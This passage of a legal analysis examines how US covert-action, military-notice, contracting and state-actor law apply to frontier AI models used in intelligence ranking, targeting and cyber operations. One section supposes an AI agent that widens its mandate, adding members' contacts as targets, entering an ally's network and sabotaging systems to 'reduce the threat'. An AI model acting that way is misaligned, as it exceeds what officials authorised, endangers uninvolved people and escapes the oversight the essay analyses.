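The statute defines covert action by its function, but this exception depends on which institution acts. For a secret strike that is part of an open campaign, the president must sign a finding if CIA officers under the agency's director carry it out, but not if soldiers under a military commander do so with the same aircraft.

The exception also covers routine support, such as logistics. It does not cover secretly recruiting foreigners to help with a future operation or secretly swaying public opinion in the target country. The Senate committee regarded both as attempts to influence events in their own right.

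The most disputed cases are missions to prepare for a possible future military operation, for instance by scouting a target. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Pentagon labelled activities as preparation wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". Much of this work was intelligence gathering, but the label often kept it from the intelligence committees. Ranking people in a country where the United States might one day fight would also fit the label.

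### Notice of military operations

Military operations have separate notice rules. Under section 130f of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber) in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation". The term includes lethal or capture operations against specific individuals by American forces or by a foreign partner coordinating with them. Some members of the defence committees also sit on the intelligence committees.

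Congress created this rule in December 2013, added the 48-hour deadline in December 2016 and has since widened the rule's scope. The rule exempted operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq until 2021.

Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets a similar rule for some cyber operations. It requires notice within 48 hours when the armed forces seek a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting. The rule applies only if the operation carries a medium or high risk of, for example, collateral effects, detection or political retaliation, or if the secretary chooses to report it anyway. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Both sections exempt covert action, which has its own notice rules.

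Breaking into a foreign network and waiting there may not count as seeking an effect. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that section 395 leaves oversight of such preparatory cyber operations unchanged. The defence committees receive a quarterly briefing on military cyber operations, but by then the operators may have been inside the network for months.

In 2018 Congress settled a long argument about whether secret military hacking needed a finding. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* now provides that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity". A "clandestine" operation is usually one that is itself secret and a "covert" operation one whose sponsor is secret, but the 2018 definition of "clandestine" includes operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge. It also covers purposes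 from preparing for hostilities to defending American networks and supporting information operations. The legislators who negotiated the final text saw "no logical, legal, or practical reason" to allow secret military activity on land and at sea but not in cyberspace. A year later, according to Watford, Congress gave the same status to military operations that counter foreign influence campaigns.

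These changes affect offensive hacking with frontier models. The general who runs the NSA also runs Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. If his staff used Mythos to disable a foreign network on military orders, the 2018 provision would apply and the president would not have to sign a finding. If the CIA used Mythos to disable the same network and hide the American role, the president would have to sign one. If NSA staff used it only to copy files, that would be intelligence collection. The press reports about Mythos don't indicate which authority the NSA was working under, so outsiders can't tell which committees should have been informed.

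### The argument over Title 10 and Title 50

Lawyers disagree about how much these labels should matter. Chesney treats the bin Laden raid as part of a longer convergence in which the military and the CIA have come to do each other's work. Panetta, then CIA director, claimed overall "command" of the raid, but officers of Joint Special Operations Command, the military headquarters for such missions, seem to have kept operational and tactical command throughout. If both accounts are accurate, a civilian intelligence chief was in charge of a military chain of command.

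Wall (2011) offers a simpler rule, under which operations ordered by the defence secretary and conducted under military command are military operations, not intelligence activities. He considers congressional overseers' attempts to reclassify military preparations as intelligence "legally and historically unsupportable", and wants Congress to reform its committees instead.

Wall's rule is easy to apply but does not quite match the covert action statute. Under the 1991 reports, a traditional military activity requires both military command and hostilities that are under way or anticipated. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Defense Department can itself carry out a covert action, and would do so under a military chain of command. A general's orders are therefore evidence, but not proof, that an operation is a traditional military activity.

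Watford, an Army lawyer, agrees with Wall that the two titles overlap, and argues that a single cyber operation can be both military activity and intelligence collection. The same implant in a foreign network can be used to copy files and later to shut the network down, perhaps by the same person. If such a tool must be put in one category in advance, he argues, operators can pick whichever accurate label brings the oversight they prefer. He would let operations carry both labels and move oversight of military-led collection from the intelligence committees to the armed services committees.

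Watford's diagnosis is persuasive, and AI strengthens it, because a model that can move from searching a network to attacking it shortens the time between the two even further. His remedy of putting all military activity before one set of committees is less convincing, because the intelligence committees would no longer see military spying that closely resembles the CIA's. They would find it harder to notice that the military and the CIA were watching the same people, or that one had adopted a model the other had rejected.

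Watford also points out that the exception for traditional military activities removes an operation from the definition of covert action, but does not obviously cancel the separate duty to tell the intelligence committees about intelligence activities. In practice, he reports, the government has treated the exception as if it did both.

### Drone strikes as a test

Lethal drone strikes are the best historical evidence of what happens when two institutions perform the same function. On 17 September 2001, President George W. Bush reportedly signed an order authorising covert action to kill or capture al-Qaeda terrorists. The CIA's first reported lethal drone strike came in November 2002, when a missile hit a vehicle in Yemen, killing a senior al-Qaeda figure and five other people. CIA director George Tenet approved the strike, and the Yemeni government had consented to it. Watford, drawing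 on Chesney, observes that the CIA and the military were now pursuing the same enemy with the same legal rationale and type of aircraft. The CIA carried out a handful of strikes a year in the mid-2000s and well over a hundred in 2010.

Congressional oversight of a drone strike depended heavily on who carried it out. A covert CIA strike required a finding, which the intelligence committees had a right to be told about. A strike by special operations forces required military orders and came under the defence committees. Section 130f did not exist until the end of 2013.

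Operations have also moved between the CIA and the military. The bin Laden raid put military personnel under the CIA's authority. The Obama administration sought from 2013 to shift strikes towards the military, and President Trump reportedly gave the CIA back its power to carry them out in 2017. Neither change required Congress to amend the covert action statute. Some writers cited by the Congressional Research Service fear that an enemy could deny prisoner-of-war status to soldiers who work under the CIA's authority.

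The public often cannot tell which institution acted. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book on AI in national security, points out that classification can hide whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a strike that killed civilians. People may therefore not know which inspector general to write to. The book describes adding AI as a "double unaccountability" problem, because it is also unclear who answers for an algorithm's mistake.

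The military label does not always mean more openness, because a committee can know that a strike took place and still lack the evidence it needs to judge it. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that since September 2025 the Pentagon had carried out at least 64 strikes on boats that it says carry drugs, killing more than 200 people. The government acknowledges these military operations, yet Congress used the 2026 defence act to withhold a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until he handed over unedited video, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes*. In June 2026 senators were still trying to obtain the videos and the underlying orders.

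### The neighbour as a target

Suppose that, in the neighbour example, somebody acts on the list. The table is based on the assumptions that the armed force is fighting an acknowledged conflict and that the CIA intends to hide the American role.

| | (a) Armed force | (b) CIA | (c) Contractor for the CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to rank people | Military orders | CIA approval, no finding | CIA approval and a contract |
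| Approval to kill | Military orders, no finding | Presidential finding | The same finding, which need not name the contractor |
| Who is told of the killing programme or strike | Four defence committees | Two intelligence committees, or eight leaders | As in (b) |
| When | Within 48 hours after the strike | Before the programme begins, unless the president delays notice | As in (b) |
| AI policy | NSPM-11; Directive 3000.09 probably not | NSPM-11 and the CIA's own rules | The same, through the CIA |

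None of these approvals creates the power to use force. That power must come from the Constitution or another statute, and the notice rules expressly add no new authority.

Under arrangement (a), section 130f requires written notice to the defence committees if American forces kill the neighbour in an operation aimed at him. The notice does not have to mention that a model ranked him, or why. In June 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari proposed a separate report on AI in the planning and targeting of that year's strikes on Iran (Ansari (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Her proposal suggests that Congress does not get this information from ordinary notices. Directive 3000.09, which covers weapon systems, probably does not apply here, judging by its definitions. The answer is less clear for a model built into a weapon's targeting software.

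Under (b), the statute clearly requires a finding for the killing but not for the ranking. It is less clear on whether the president must tell the committees about each strike. One finding can support a whole programme, but the president must also notify Congress of any "significant undertaking" under it, and must consider whether an activity involves a significant risk of loss of life, as a drone strike plainly does. The natural reading is that a strike on a new kind of target requires fresh notice, while a further strike on a target the committees already know about may not, but the wording leaves the president room to decide otherwise.

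The statute does not require a finding to mention AI. A finding written when analysts compiled the target list by hand could remain in force after a model took over the task. Replacing the analysts might be a "significant change" that the president has to report, particularly if the list grew from twenty names to two thousand. But an agency lawyer could argue that only the method of preparing for the action had changed. The committees would then have to rely on their general right to information about covert action, and they would need to know what to ask for.

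Arrangement (c) adds the contractor, and the notice duty still applies because it extends to covert actions "carried out for or on behalf of" an agency. The statute does not settle whether the finding should also disclose the use of the contractor's suppliers. Suppose the contractor licenses its model from one firm and buys location data from another, and neither firm has a contract with the government. Each might be a third party whose use the finding should disclose, if it participates "in any significant way". The argument for disclosing the model supplier's role is stronger if its engineers tune the model for the operation than if it only sells a standard licence.

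A contractor working for the armed forces would raise a different problem, because the 1991 compromise requires military personnel to execute the operation as well as command it. A contractor that only maintains the ranking software is probably giving routine support. But if its staff decide which names go to the drone crew and an officer approves them without review, the contractor comes closer to executing the operation, which weakens the Pentagon's claim that it needs no finding.

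### An AI agent that widens the operation

The hardest case is an AI agent that does more than anyone told it to. Suppose a finding authorises lethal covert action against members of one armed group. The CIA assigns an AI agent to find them and allows it to search new data and revise its criteria as it learns. The neighbour could end up on the target list in two ways.

If the agent wrongly concludes from the phone records that he is a member, it has made a mistake of fact, and the finding still covers the operation, much as it would if a human analyst had made the same error. However, his death would probably be a "significant failure", which the CIA must report to the intelligence committees.

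Alternatively, the agent might find that frequent contact with members predicts future attacks, and start to list those contacts as targets too. If officers act on that list, the operation goes beyond a presidential finding limited to members, because the president did not approve action against their contacts. The statute does not mention software, so this is an inference from the requirement that the president approve the action.

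The legal consequences are strict on paper. Except in the 48-hour emergency, a later finding cannot legalise what has already happened, and section 3094 forbids spending money on a covert action that no finding covers. If the original finding is broad enough to include contacts, the operation stays within it, but the change may still require written notice. In deciding whether it does, the president must consider the risk to life and whether the activity expands existing authorities, costs significant sums, or risks exposing sources or damaging diplomatic relations. An agent that extends its search into an ally's telephone network could meet several of these conditions.

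An agency might argue that nobody authorised the extension, so the president never approved an unlawful covert action and the agent malfunctioned. That argument is plausible if officers stop the agent as soon as they notice. It becomes very weak once they know what the agent is doing and keep using its results, because they have then adopted the wider operation.

Agents cause similar trouble for the intelligence exception, which depends on an activity's primary purpose. An agent sent to copy files may disable a security program to stay in the network. If the disruption only serves the copying, the operation probably remains intelligence collection. If the agent then sabotages the network because its instructions rewarded "reducing the threat", the statute has no rule for deciding whose purpose counts. Purpose in this statute has always meant the purpose of people, so the most defensible answer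 is to look at what the officers asked for and what they allowed to continue.

Agency lawyers would have to catch the change before anyone acted on it. The Miller Center excerpt warns that lawyers will struggle to know which factors an algorithm weighs, and that broad legal authorities are hard to translate into a system's instructions. A finding may be a few pages of deliberately general language. To keep an agent within it, someone has to turn that language into specific limits on countries, networks and categories of people, and make the agent stop for approval when it reaches one. Without such limits, the CIA may not discover that the operation has grown until the neighbour's name appears on the list, when it will be too late to notify Congress before a significant change, as the CIA is required to do.

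## Work that only government may do

Under the covert action statute, a contractor may take a significant part in a lethal operation once the president has signed a finding. But separate federal contracting rules bar an agency from hiring a contractor to perform an inherently governmental function, a task so closely tied to the public interest that US law requires government employees to perform it. If deciding whom to watch or kill is such a task, the contractor in arrangement (c) may help prepare the list, but an official must decide who stays on it.

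### The definition and its two tests

Congress defined "inherently governmental function" in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), part of the White House budget office, made that definition the standard for the executive branch in Policy Letter 11-01. The office mistakenly addressed the letter only to civilian departments, and a correction a few months later confirmed that it also covers defence agencies.

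The definition of work that only government may do is nearly circular, because it reserves for government employees whatever is too public for anyone else to do. Its examples are more useful, and include binding the United States by contract or order, advancing its interests by military or diplomatic action, and acting in ways that "significantly affect the life, liberty, or property of private persons". The definition does not normally cover gathering information for officials, advising them or making recommendations to them. A ranked list of names is a recommendation, so a contractor's lawyer would first argue that this exclusion covers it.

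When a task is not on the letter's list of examples, an agency applies two tests, and meeting either one makes the task inherently governmental. The first is whether the task is by nature an exercise of sovereign power. Arresting a person, sentencing a convict to prison and representing the country at an international body all meet this test, however little choice the person doing them has.

A task meets the other test, which concerns discretion, if the person doing it commits the government to one course of action when others were open. A contractor may still make such choices if agency rules set a range of acceptable decisions and officials meaningfully oversee the contractor, with final approval where necessary. The letter accepts that contractors routinely use judgment in choosing their methods, deciding whom to consult and emphasising some conclusions over others.

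An agency delegates too much if the contractor's product is so close to the final decision that it "effectively preempt[s]" the official's judgment. Under the letter, agencies should consider whether time pressure or working conditions prevent real control. In a passage about contract prices, the office explains that the government is a "rubber stamp" when it depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft independently or consider alternatives.

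Some members of the public had proposed a further test, which would have reserved a task for government if handing it over created serious risks because outsiders are hard to control. The office rejected this test because it expected it to add confusion without changing the results much. That was a reasonable prediction about human contractors in 2011. With AI, the test could change the results, since a firm's model might leave every formal decision to an official and still be very hard to control.

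### Combat, security and intelligence

The letter lists combat, the command of military forces, and "the direction and control of intelligence and counter-intelligence operations" among inherently governmental functions. It also lists guarding people or places in direct support of combat, reinforcing others already in combat, and security work that the responsible official thinks could well turn into combat. Contractors may still defend themselves and others against an imminent threat.

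The list of work that only government may do does not include intelligence analysis. About 30,000 people signed a form letter asking the office to reserve all intelligence activities and all security work for government employees, but the office declined. Contractors may therefore analyse intelligence but may not direct an operation. Choosing whom to put under surveillance seems closer to direction than to analysis, because it determines where the agency sends its people and equipment.

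Contracting officers apply the rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the administration has been rewriting since 2025. The council that maintains it released a new Part 7 on 15 August 2025, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24 and 44*. Agencies have adopted the new text through "class deviations", which let them depart from the regulation before the council formally amends it. Defence contracting officers have had to use the new text since 1 February 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*.

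On 23 June 2026 the council proposed a permanent version. It would move the passage on inherently governmental functions to Part 37, which covers service contracts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The comment period ended on 23 July, and the proposal gave no date for a final rule.

The rewritten Part 7 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), published as *FAR Overhaul*, still forbids agencies to use contracts for inherently governmental functions, and it still lists commanding forces and directing intelligence operations among them. The list omits combat, although the procurement office added combat to its own list in 2011 and planned to update the FAR to match. Since the FAR's list is expressly incomplete, the omission does not allow an agency to hire contractors to fight, but a contracting officer who checks only the FAR will not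 find combat there.

### Tasks close to the line

The letter also describes tasks "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions, which fall between reserved work and ordinary services. Examples include drafting policy documents, giving officials legal advice and transporting prisoners. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must first give special consideration to using its own employees. If it hires a contractor, it must limit the contractor's discretion in the contract and assign enough qualified staff to supervise. It must also label the contractor's work where outsiders might mistake it for the government's, and address conflicts of interest.

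Ranking people for surveillance fits the description well, though it is not among the examples. The ranking feeds into a decision that belongs to an official, and a small change in how the official works can turn the recommendation into the decision. The letter also advises agencies to divide a function into separate activities. For the ranking, these might be cleaning the data, scoring each person, setting the cut-off score for sending a name forward, and approving names. A contractor could do the first two under supervision. The cut-off is harder to classify, because officials never see the names that fall below it.

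Intelligence Community Directive 612, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2009, covers "core contract personnel", contractors who work alongside government staff on collection, analysis and similar tasks. It bars them from inherently governmental work. Agencies may use them for reasons such as meeting a surge in demand, carrying out a one-off task, supplying rare expertise or filling a staff shortage. The directive was written about people, so it fits poorly when a firm supplies a model and sends hardly anyone to work at the agency.

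### The constitutional limit

A constitutional doctrine separate from the contracting rules limits the delegation of public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and their miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission approved or changed them. A private body may therefore help exercise public power if it remains subordinate to an agency.

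The Court applied this reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculates how much money a federal telephone and internet subsidy fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the figures to set what telecoms firms must pay. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, the figures take effect. The challengers called this a rubber stamp, but the Court upheld the arrangement because the commission sets the rules, appoints the company's board and can change the result.

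An agency that hires a contractor to rank people could say much the same, since it wrote the contract, can reject any name, and can end the arrangement. The comparison is imperfect because deciding who looks dangerous leaves more room for judgment than forecasting the cost of subsidies under detailed rules. Even so, the constitutional doctrine seems to demand less than the procurement letter, which covers both officials' power to overrule the work and how they actually review it.

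Whether a private person's act counts as the state's is a separate question, which lawyers call attribution. An agency could break the contracting rules by letting a firm choose whom to watch, and the firm's choice could still count as the government's act in a claim for damages.

### An approval that takes seconds

Suppose a contractor's model ranks people for surveillance and an official approves each name before anyone acts on it. On paper, the official makes every decision. Whether the official really does depends on how much time they have, what evidence they see and how often they reject a name. The table uses invented numbers to show cases where these conditions differ.

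| Case | Names per hour | Evidence shown | Names rejected | Who probably exercised the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Score only | 0.1% | The contractor |
| B | 600 | All records | 0.1% | The contractor |
| C | 6 | Score only | 0.1% | The contractor |
| D | 6 | All records | 0.1% | Unclear |
| E | 6 | All records | 12% | The official |
| F | 600 | Score only | 12% | Unclear |

At 600 names an hour, the official has six seconds for each. In case B the records are available, but nobody can read them in that time. In case C the official has ten minutes but no records to read. Both approvals come close to what the letter describes as a rubber stamp, because the official cannot evaluate the recommendation independently. The neighbour would probably remain a suspect in all of the first three cases. To clear him, someone would have to notice that he lives next door to the real suspect.

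The rejection rate is weaker evidence of whether an official is reviewing the work than it looks. The official in case D may reject almost nobody because the model is very good, or because disagreeing with it means extra paperwork. The official in case F spends six seconds on each name and rejects 12% of them, perhaps at random or because a separate list shows that those people are already under surveillance. An agency could test whether officials are reviewing the work by adding 100 deliberately false entries to the queue. An official who catches 90 is reviewing the work, and one who catches five is not (again, the numbers are invented).

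There is a good argument that even the fast approvals can be lawful, because the letter lets a contractor make choices within limits that the agency has set. If officials decided in advance to watch everyone who had phoned a known bomb-maker at least three times, a contractor who applies that rule has little discretion. A six-second check may then be enough, because the officials exercised their judgment when they wrote the rule. The argument does not work well for a frontier model that weighs hundreds of facts about each person. Telling such a model to find "people who may pose a threat" leaves most of the judgment to whoever trained and configured it.

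Real review would take a lot of staff time. At 600 names an hour, the model produces 4,800 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing each name for ten minutes would take 800 hours, a full day's work for 100 officials. An agency that cannot spare them could shorten the list, as the letter's requirement of sufficient trained staff seems to imply, but it would then lose some of the speed for which it bought the model.

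If an agency finds that a contractor has taken over an inherently governmental function, the letter requires the agency to correct the problem promptly, by strengthening oversight or bringing the work in-house. But nobody can enforce the letter in court, so the neighbour could not use it to challenge his place on the list, even if he learned he was on it.

### A supplier's model in government hands

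The rule is harder to apply when the agency's own staff run the model. Suppose CIA officers operate it on CIA computers, while the firm that trained it sends a new version every month. Everyone who handles the list is a federal employee, so on a literal reading, no contractor performs the function, and the model is a tool like a spreadsheet.

*FAR Overhaul* supports that reading, because its ban applies to "all contracts for services". According to Wiley, the June proposal would define a service contract as one whose primary purpose is "obtaining services". A software licence with some technical help might not count as one, while a contract for the firm's engineers to adapt the model at the agency probably would. The FAR generally does not apply to "other transactions", the type of agreement the Pentagon used for its $200 million deal with OpenAI in June 2025.

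The procurement office's letter gives some support to a broader reading. It requires officials who rely on a contractor's work product to ensure that the final decision reflects their independent conclusions, and it specifically mentions recommendations and analyses. A trained model is plainly the firm's work product, but it is less clear whether each ranking the model produces on government computers is too.

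Updates strengthen the case for the broader reading. If Monday's version replaces a third of the top 200 names while the officers' instructions and the data stay the same, nobody in the agency has chosen to watch the new people, and the firm's engineers may not know that the ranking changed. Under the FAR, an official must confirm in writing that none of the contracted work is inherently governmental, and must do so again when the agency modifies the statement of work. An update doesn't modify that statement, so it doesn't trigger a new check. Requiring a check after any update that substantially changes the results would close this gap with fairly little effort.

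The broader reading still would not cover a model that the agency had built itself. An official could approve the names it produced just as quickly, with the same effect on the neighbour, and no contractor would be involved. These rules were designed to protect public decisions from private control, not from automation, so broadening the definition of a contractor will only partly solve the problem.

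### Private hacking with government help

Offensive hacking raises the same question about who may act for the state. The procurement letter says that security work in a volatile place may be inherently governmental if officials cannot foresee what will happen or specify acceptable conduct in advance. An AI agent operating on its own in a foreign network would often fit that description. The letter's list does not mention cyber operations, so it covers them only if they count as combat or as the direction of intelligence operations.

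Section 613 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S.4615, 2026) would bar intelligence agencies from giving intelligence or support to an offensive cyber operation by a "nongovernmental entity". An agency could still support an entity that acts on the agency's behalf and under its authorities and supervision, or one that the president has otherwise authorised to conduct the operation. The committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026, and the Senate placed it on its calendar, which makes it available for debate. The bill would still have to pass both chambers before going to the president.

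The section does not reserve hacking for government employees. A firm could break into a foreign network for the CIA as long as the CIA supervised it, but the bill does not define supervision. An agency might claim to supervise an operation that the firm's AI agent carries out in minutes, even if an officer only reads summaries afterwards. The exception for presidential authorisation is even wider because the section sets no conditions for it and does not require the president to tell Congress. Separate notice rules would still apply to operations that met the definition of covert action.

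Some definitions are probably broader than the committee intended. A nongovernmental entity is any entity outside the US government, which, read literally, includes Britain's intelligence agencies. An offensive operation is any activity in cyberspace, or preparation for it, that "affects" a system the entity does not own or lawfully operate. The first exception covers only an entity working for the agency that provides the support, so the NSA could not help a firm that was hacking for the CIA unless the firm was also working for the NSA or had the president's authorisation.

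Section 613 would mainly affect a firm that attacks foreign hackers on its own initiative and asks an intelligence agency for targets. The agency would have to refuse, take control of the operation or obtain the president's approval. Any of these would make it easier to tell who was responsible. The section would not stop the firm from acting without the agency's help, although laws against computer intrusion might.

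### The argument over outsourcing

Paul Verkuil, an administrative law scholar, argues in *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007) that important public decisions belong to officials who swear an oath to the Constitution and answer to the public through elected leaders. He also worries that outsourcing weakens the government's ability to supervise contractors, because as they replace experienced staff, fewer people remain who can judge their work.

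Jon Michaels, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Constitutional Coup* (2017) that outsourcing removes a check inside the executive branch. Career civil servants have legal protection against dismissal for political reasons, so they can resist an agency head who wants something unlawful or unwise. Contractors have less reason to object because they depend on the agency for their next contract. Political leaders may welcome the loss of this check. *All the President's Spies*, an article Michaels published in 2008, describes how intelligence agencies obtained data through informal cooperation with private companies, which helped the agencies avoid oversight.

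Michaels's argument also applies to AI, whether a contractor or the agency runs the model. An analyst told to compile a list of political opponents may refuse or complain to the inspector general. If one officer can compile the list with a model, fewer people can refuse.

The case for contractors is strongest where the government lacks the skill and cannot acquire it quickly. No intelligence agency is known to have trained a frontier model, and the NSA reportedly relied on Anthropic's engineers to adapt Mythos. Firms can also add staff for a crisis and let them go afterwards, while federal hiring is slow, particularly for jobs that need a security clearance. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy shares much of this view. In its letter, the office credits contractors with expertise, innovation and cost-effective support, and states that relying on them is not "by itself, a cause for concern".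 About 240 people who sent another form letter feared that even the office's moderate approach would discourage managers from using private firms.

Michaels's point about job protection is persuasive but not a reason to keep suppliers out of national security work altogether, because civil servants without a good model may do the work worse. Verkuil's worry about lost expertise is harder to answer for AI. Agencies usually hire a frontier AI firm because it knows things they do not. According to the letter, an official who depends completely on that knowledge is only a rubber stamp. An agency can keep the supplier and still reduce this dependence if its own staff can test the model, plant false cases and understand why rankings change.

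The letter already requires something similar for "critical functions", those an agency needs to control its mission. Contractors may perform them, but the agency must have enough skilled employees to oversee the work and must be able to continue it with its own staff or another firm if a contractor fails to deliver. The NSA's partial loss of access to Mythos illustrates the need for such a fallback.

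## When a firm's act counts as the state's, and who is liable

The neighbour cannot sue under the contracting rules. If the ranking harms him, he has to rely on the Constitution, international law or tort law (the law of compensation for private wrongs), and somebody must then decide whether the ranking was the firm's act or the state's. Much depends on this decision, called attribution, because the US Constitution restrains the government but mostly does not apply to private firms, while tort law covers firms but allows a person to sue the federal government only where Congress has agreed to it.

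### The American tests

The Supreme Court restated the main tests for when a private body counts as a state actor in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a case about a non-profit that ran public-access television channels in New York. A private body can qualify when it performs a function that traditionally only governments have performed, when the government compels it to take a particular action, or when the government acts jointly with it.

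The leading case on public functions is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). A shipbuilding company owned an entire town, and the Court held that the state could not punish a Jehovah's Witness for handing out leaflets there against the company's wishes. Later courts have kept the public-function test narrow, limiting it to functions exclusive to the state. Running a public election qualifies, but supplying a city's electricity does not. A court would probably not treat surveillance as exclusive to the state, because private detectives, insurers and credit bureaus have long investigated people too.

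Courts look to *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) on questions of compulsion. Under that case, a state is responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or encouraged the decision so significantly that the law treats the choice as the state's. New York paid for patients in private nursing homes and pressed the homes not to keep people in costlier care than they needed. The Court still treated each decision to move a patient as the home's own, because it rested on medical judgment.

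*Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982) is the usual authority on joint action. An oil company claimed that a truck-stop operator owed it money, and had a court clerk and a sheriff freeze his property before trial. The company became a state actor by using the state's officers this way.

Public funding and a government contract do not by themselves make a firm's acts the state's. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school funded almost entirely by public money was not a state actor when it dismissed teachers. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a private doctor who treated prisoners under a part-time contract was a state actor, because the state owed the prisoners medical care and had delegated that duty to him. A contract analyst who decides for an agency who belongs on a watchlist resembles the prison doctor more than the school, because he does the agency's own work and the people affected never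 chose to deal with him.

Searches have a separate test. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not cover a private person who goes through someone's papers and then takes them to the police. It does cover one who acts as the government's "instrument or agent". In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules ordered railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and merely allowed tests in some other situations. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles, made plain that it preferred testing and wanted to share the results. (It then upheld the tests as reasonable.)

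In the later case of *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's automatic filter matched an email attachment to a known image of child abuse and forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit with duties and funding from Congress. An analyst there opened the email and its other attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, concluded that the centre was a governmental body or, failing that, the government's agent. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), on police access to phone location data, he wrote that officials also conduct a search when they enlist a private party to look for them.

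### State responsibility in international law

If the neighbour is a foreigner abroad, the Constitution will probably not help him, but his government might complain to the United States under international law. The standard text on state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations expert body, completed in 2001. International courts rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty.

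Under Article 5, the conduct of a person or firm counts as the state's if the state's law empowered them to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and they were acting in that capacity. The commission's example is a security company whose staff work as prison guards. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if the firm exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. Article 8 covers people without such legal power who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

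The control test is hard to meet. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to it because it had lacked effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, a state would be responsible for a data firm's ranking of a particular population if it had instructed the firm to do it, but not for everything the firm does merely because the state is its biggest customer.

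The difference between Articles 5 and 8 matters when an AI agent does more than its users wanted. If the firm has legal authority to exercise public power, the state is responsible for the excess under Article 7. If the firm only follows instructions, Article 7 does not normally apply, and the commission's commentary suggests considering whether the excess was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Searching one database too many while looking for the right people is probably incidental, but sabotaging networks probably isn't, so the state would probably not be responsible for the sabotage unless officials learned of it and adopted the results.

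A state is still responsible for its own acts. If soldiers or CIA officers kill the neighbour, the killing is the state's act, no matter who wrote the list.

The Montreux Document of 2008 applies these rules to private military and security companies. Seventeen states, including the United States, Britain and China, agreed its text, and others have joined since. The document creates no new legal duties. According to it, hiring a company does not in itself make a state responsible for what the company does, but the state keeps its own obligations and must provide reparation for violations that the law attributes to it. The document also gives practical advice on vetting and supervising companies and on deciding which services not to contract out, particularly where staff might take a direct part in hostilities.

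Its definition covers companies "irrespective of how they describe themselves", and its examples include operating weapon systems and guarding people. A firm that ranks people, working from an office in Virginia, is not clearly covered. But the list of examples is open, so a state could treat such a firm as covered when the ranking feeds directly into targeting.

### Should an AI vendor count as a state actor?

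Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), argue that American courts should sometimes hold the vendor of an AI system to the Constitution. They examined lawsuits over software used to cut disabled people's care, rate teachers and accuse unemployed people of fraud. In Houston, the school district rated teachers with a private company's secret formula, and a federal judge found in 2017 that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. Officials in these lawsuits often defended themselves by saying that they did not understand the system they had bought. Crawford and Schultz reason that nobody is accountable if the agency cannot explain the decision and the vendor has no duty to the public. They would therefore use the existing tests of public function, compulsion and joint participation to treat developers as state actors when their systems directly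 influence government decisions.

The proposal fits a vendor that builds a benefits formula for one state, but it fits the supplier of a general-purpose model less well. That supplier may not know that an agency is ranking people with its model, and if it never sees the man's case, it can hardly give him notice or a hearing. "Directly influence" is also a looser standard than the Court has applied. The nursing homes in *Blum* influenced how the state spent its money, but the Court still treated them as private actors.

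Even if every US court accepted Crawford and Schultz's argument, a firm working for the CIA could be a state actor and still owe no damages under the Constitution to people whose rights it violated. A federal statute, section 1983, lets people sue those who violate their rights under the authority of *state* law, including some private firms, but no equivalent statute covers federal authority. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to allow constitutional damages claims against a private company that ran a halfway house for the federal prison service.

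Their argument is strongest where the vendor makes the choices that decide individual cases and withholds those choices from its customer. A supplier that adapts a model to an agency's work, as Anthropic's engineers reportedly did at the NSA, is closer to that situation than one that sells a standard licence.

### When the agency buys only the ranking

In arrangement (d), where a firm works from data it lawfully holds, the outcome depends more on how much of the search the agency asked for than on whether the agency paid.

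Suppose the firm already scores millions of people for landlords and insurers, and the agency buys the same subscription. The scoring would almost certainly still count as a private act under every American test and under Article 8, because the firm did it for its own reasons and no official compelled or helped it.

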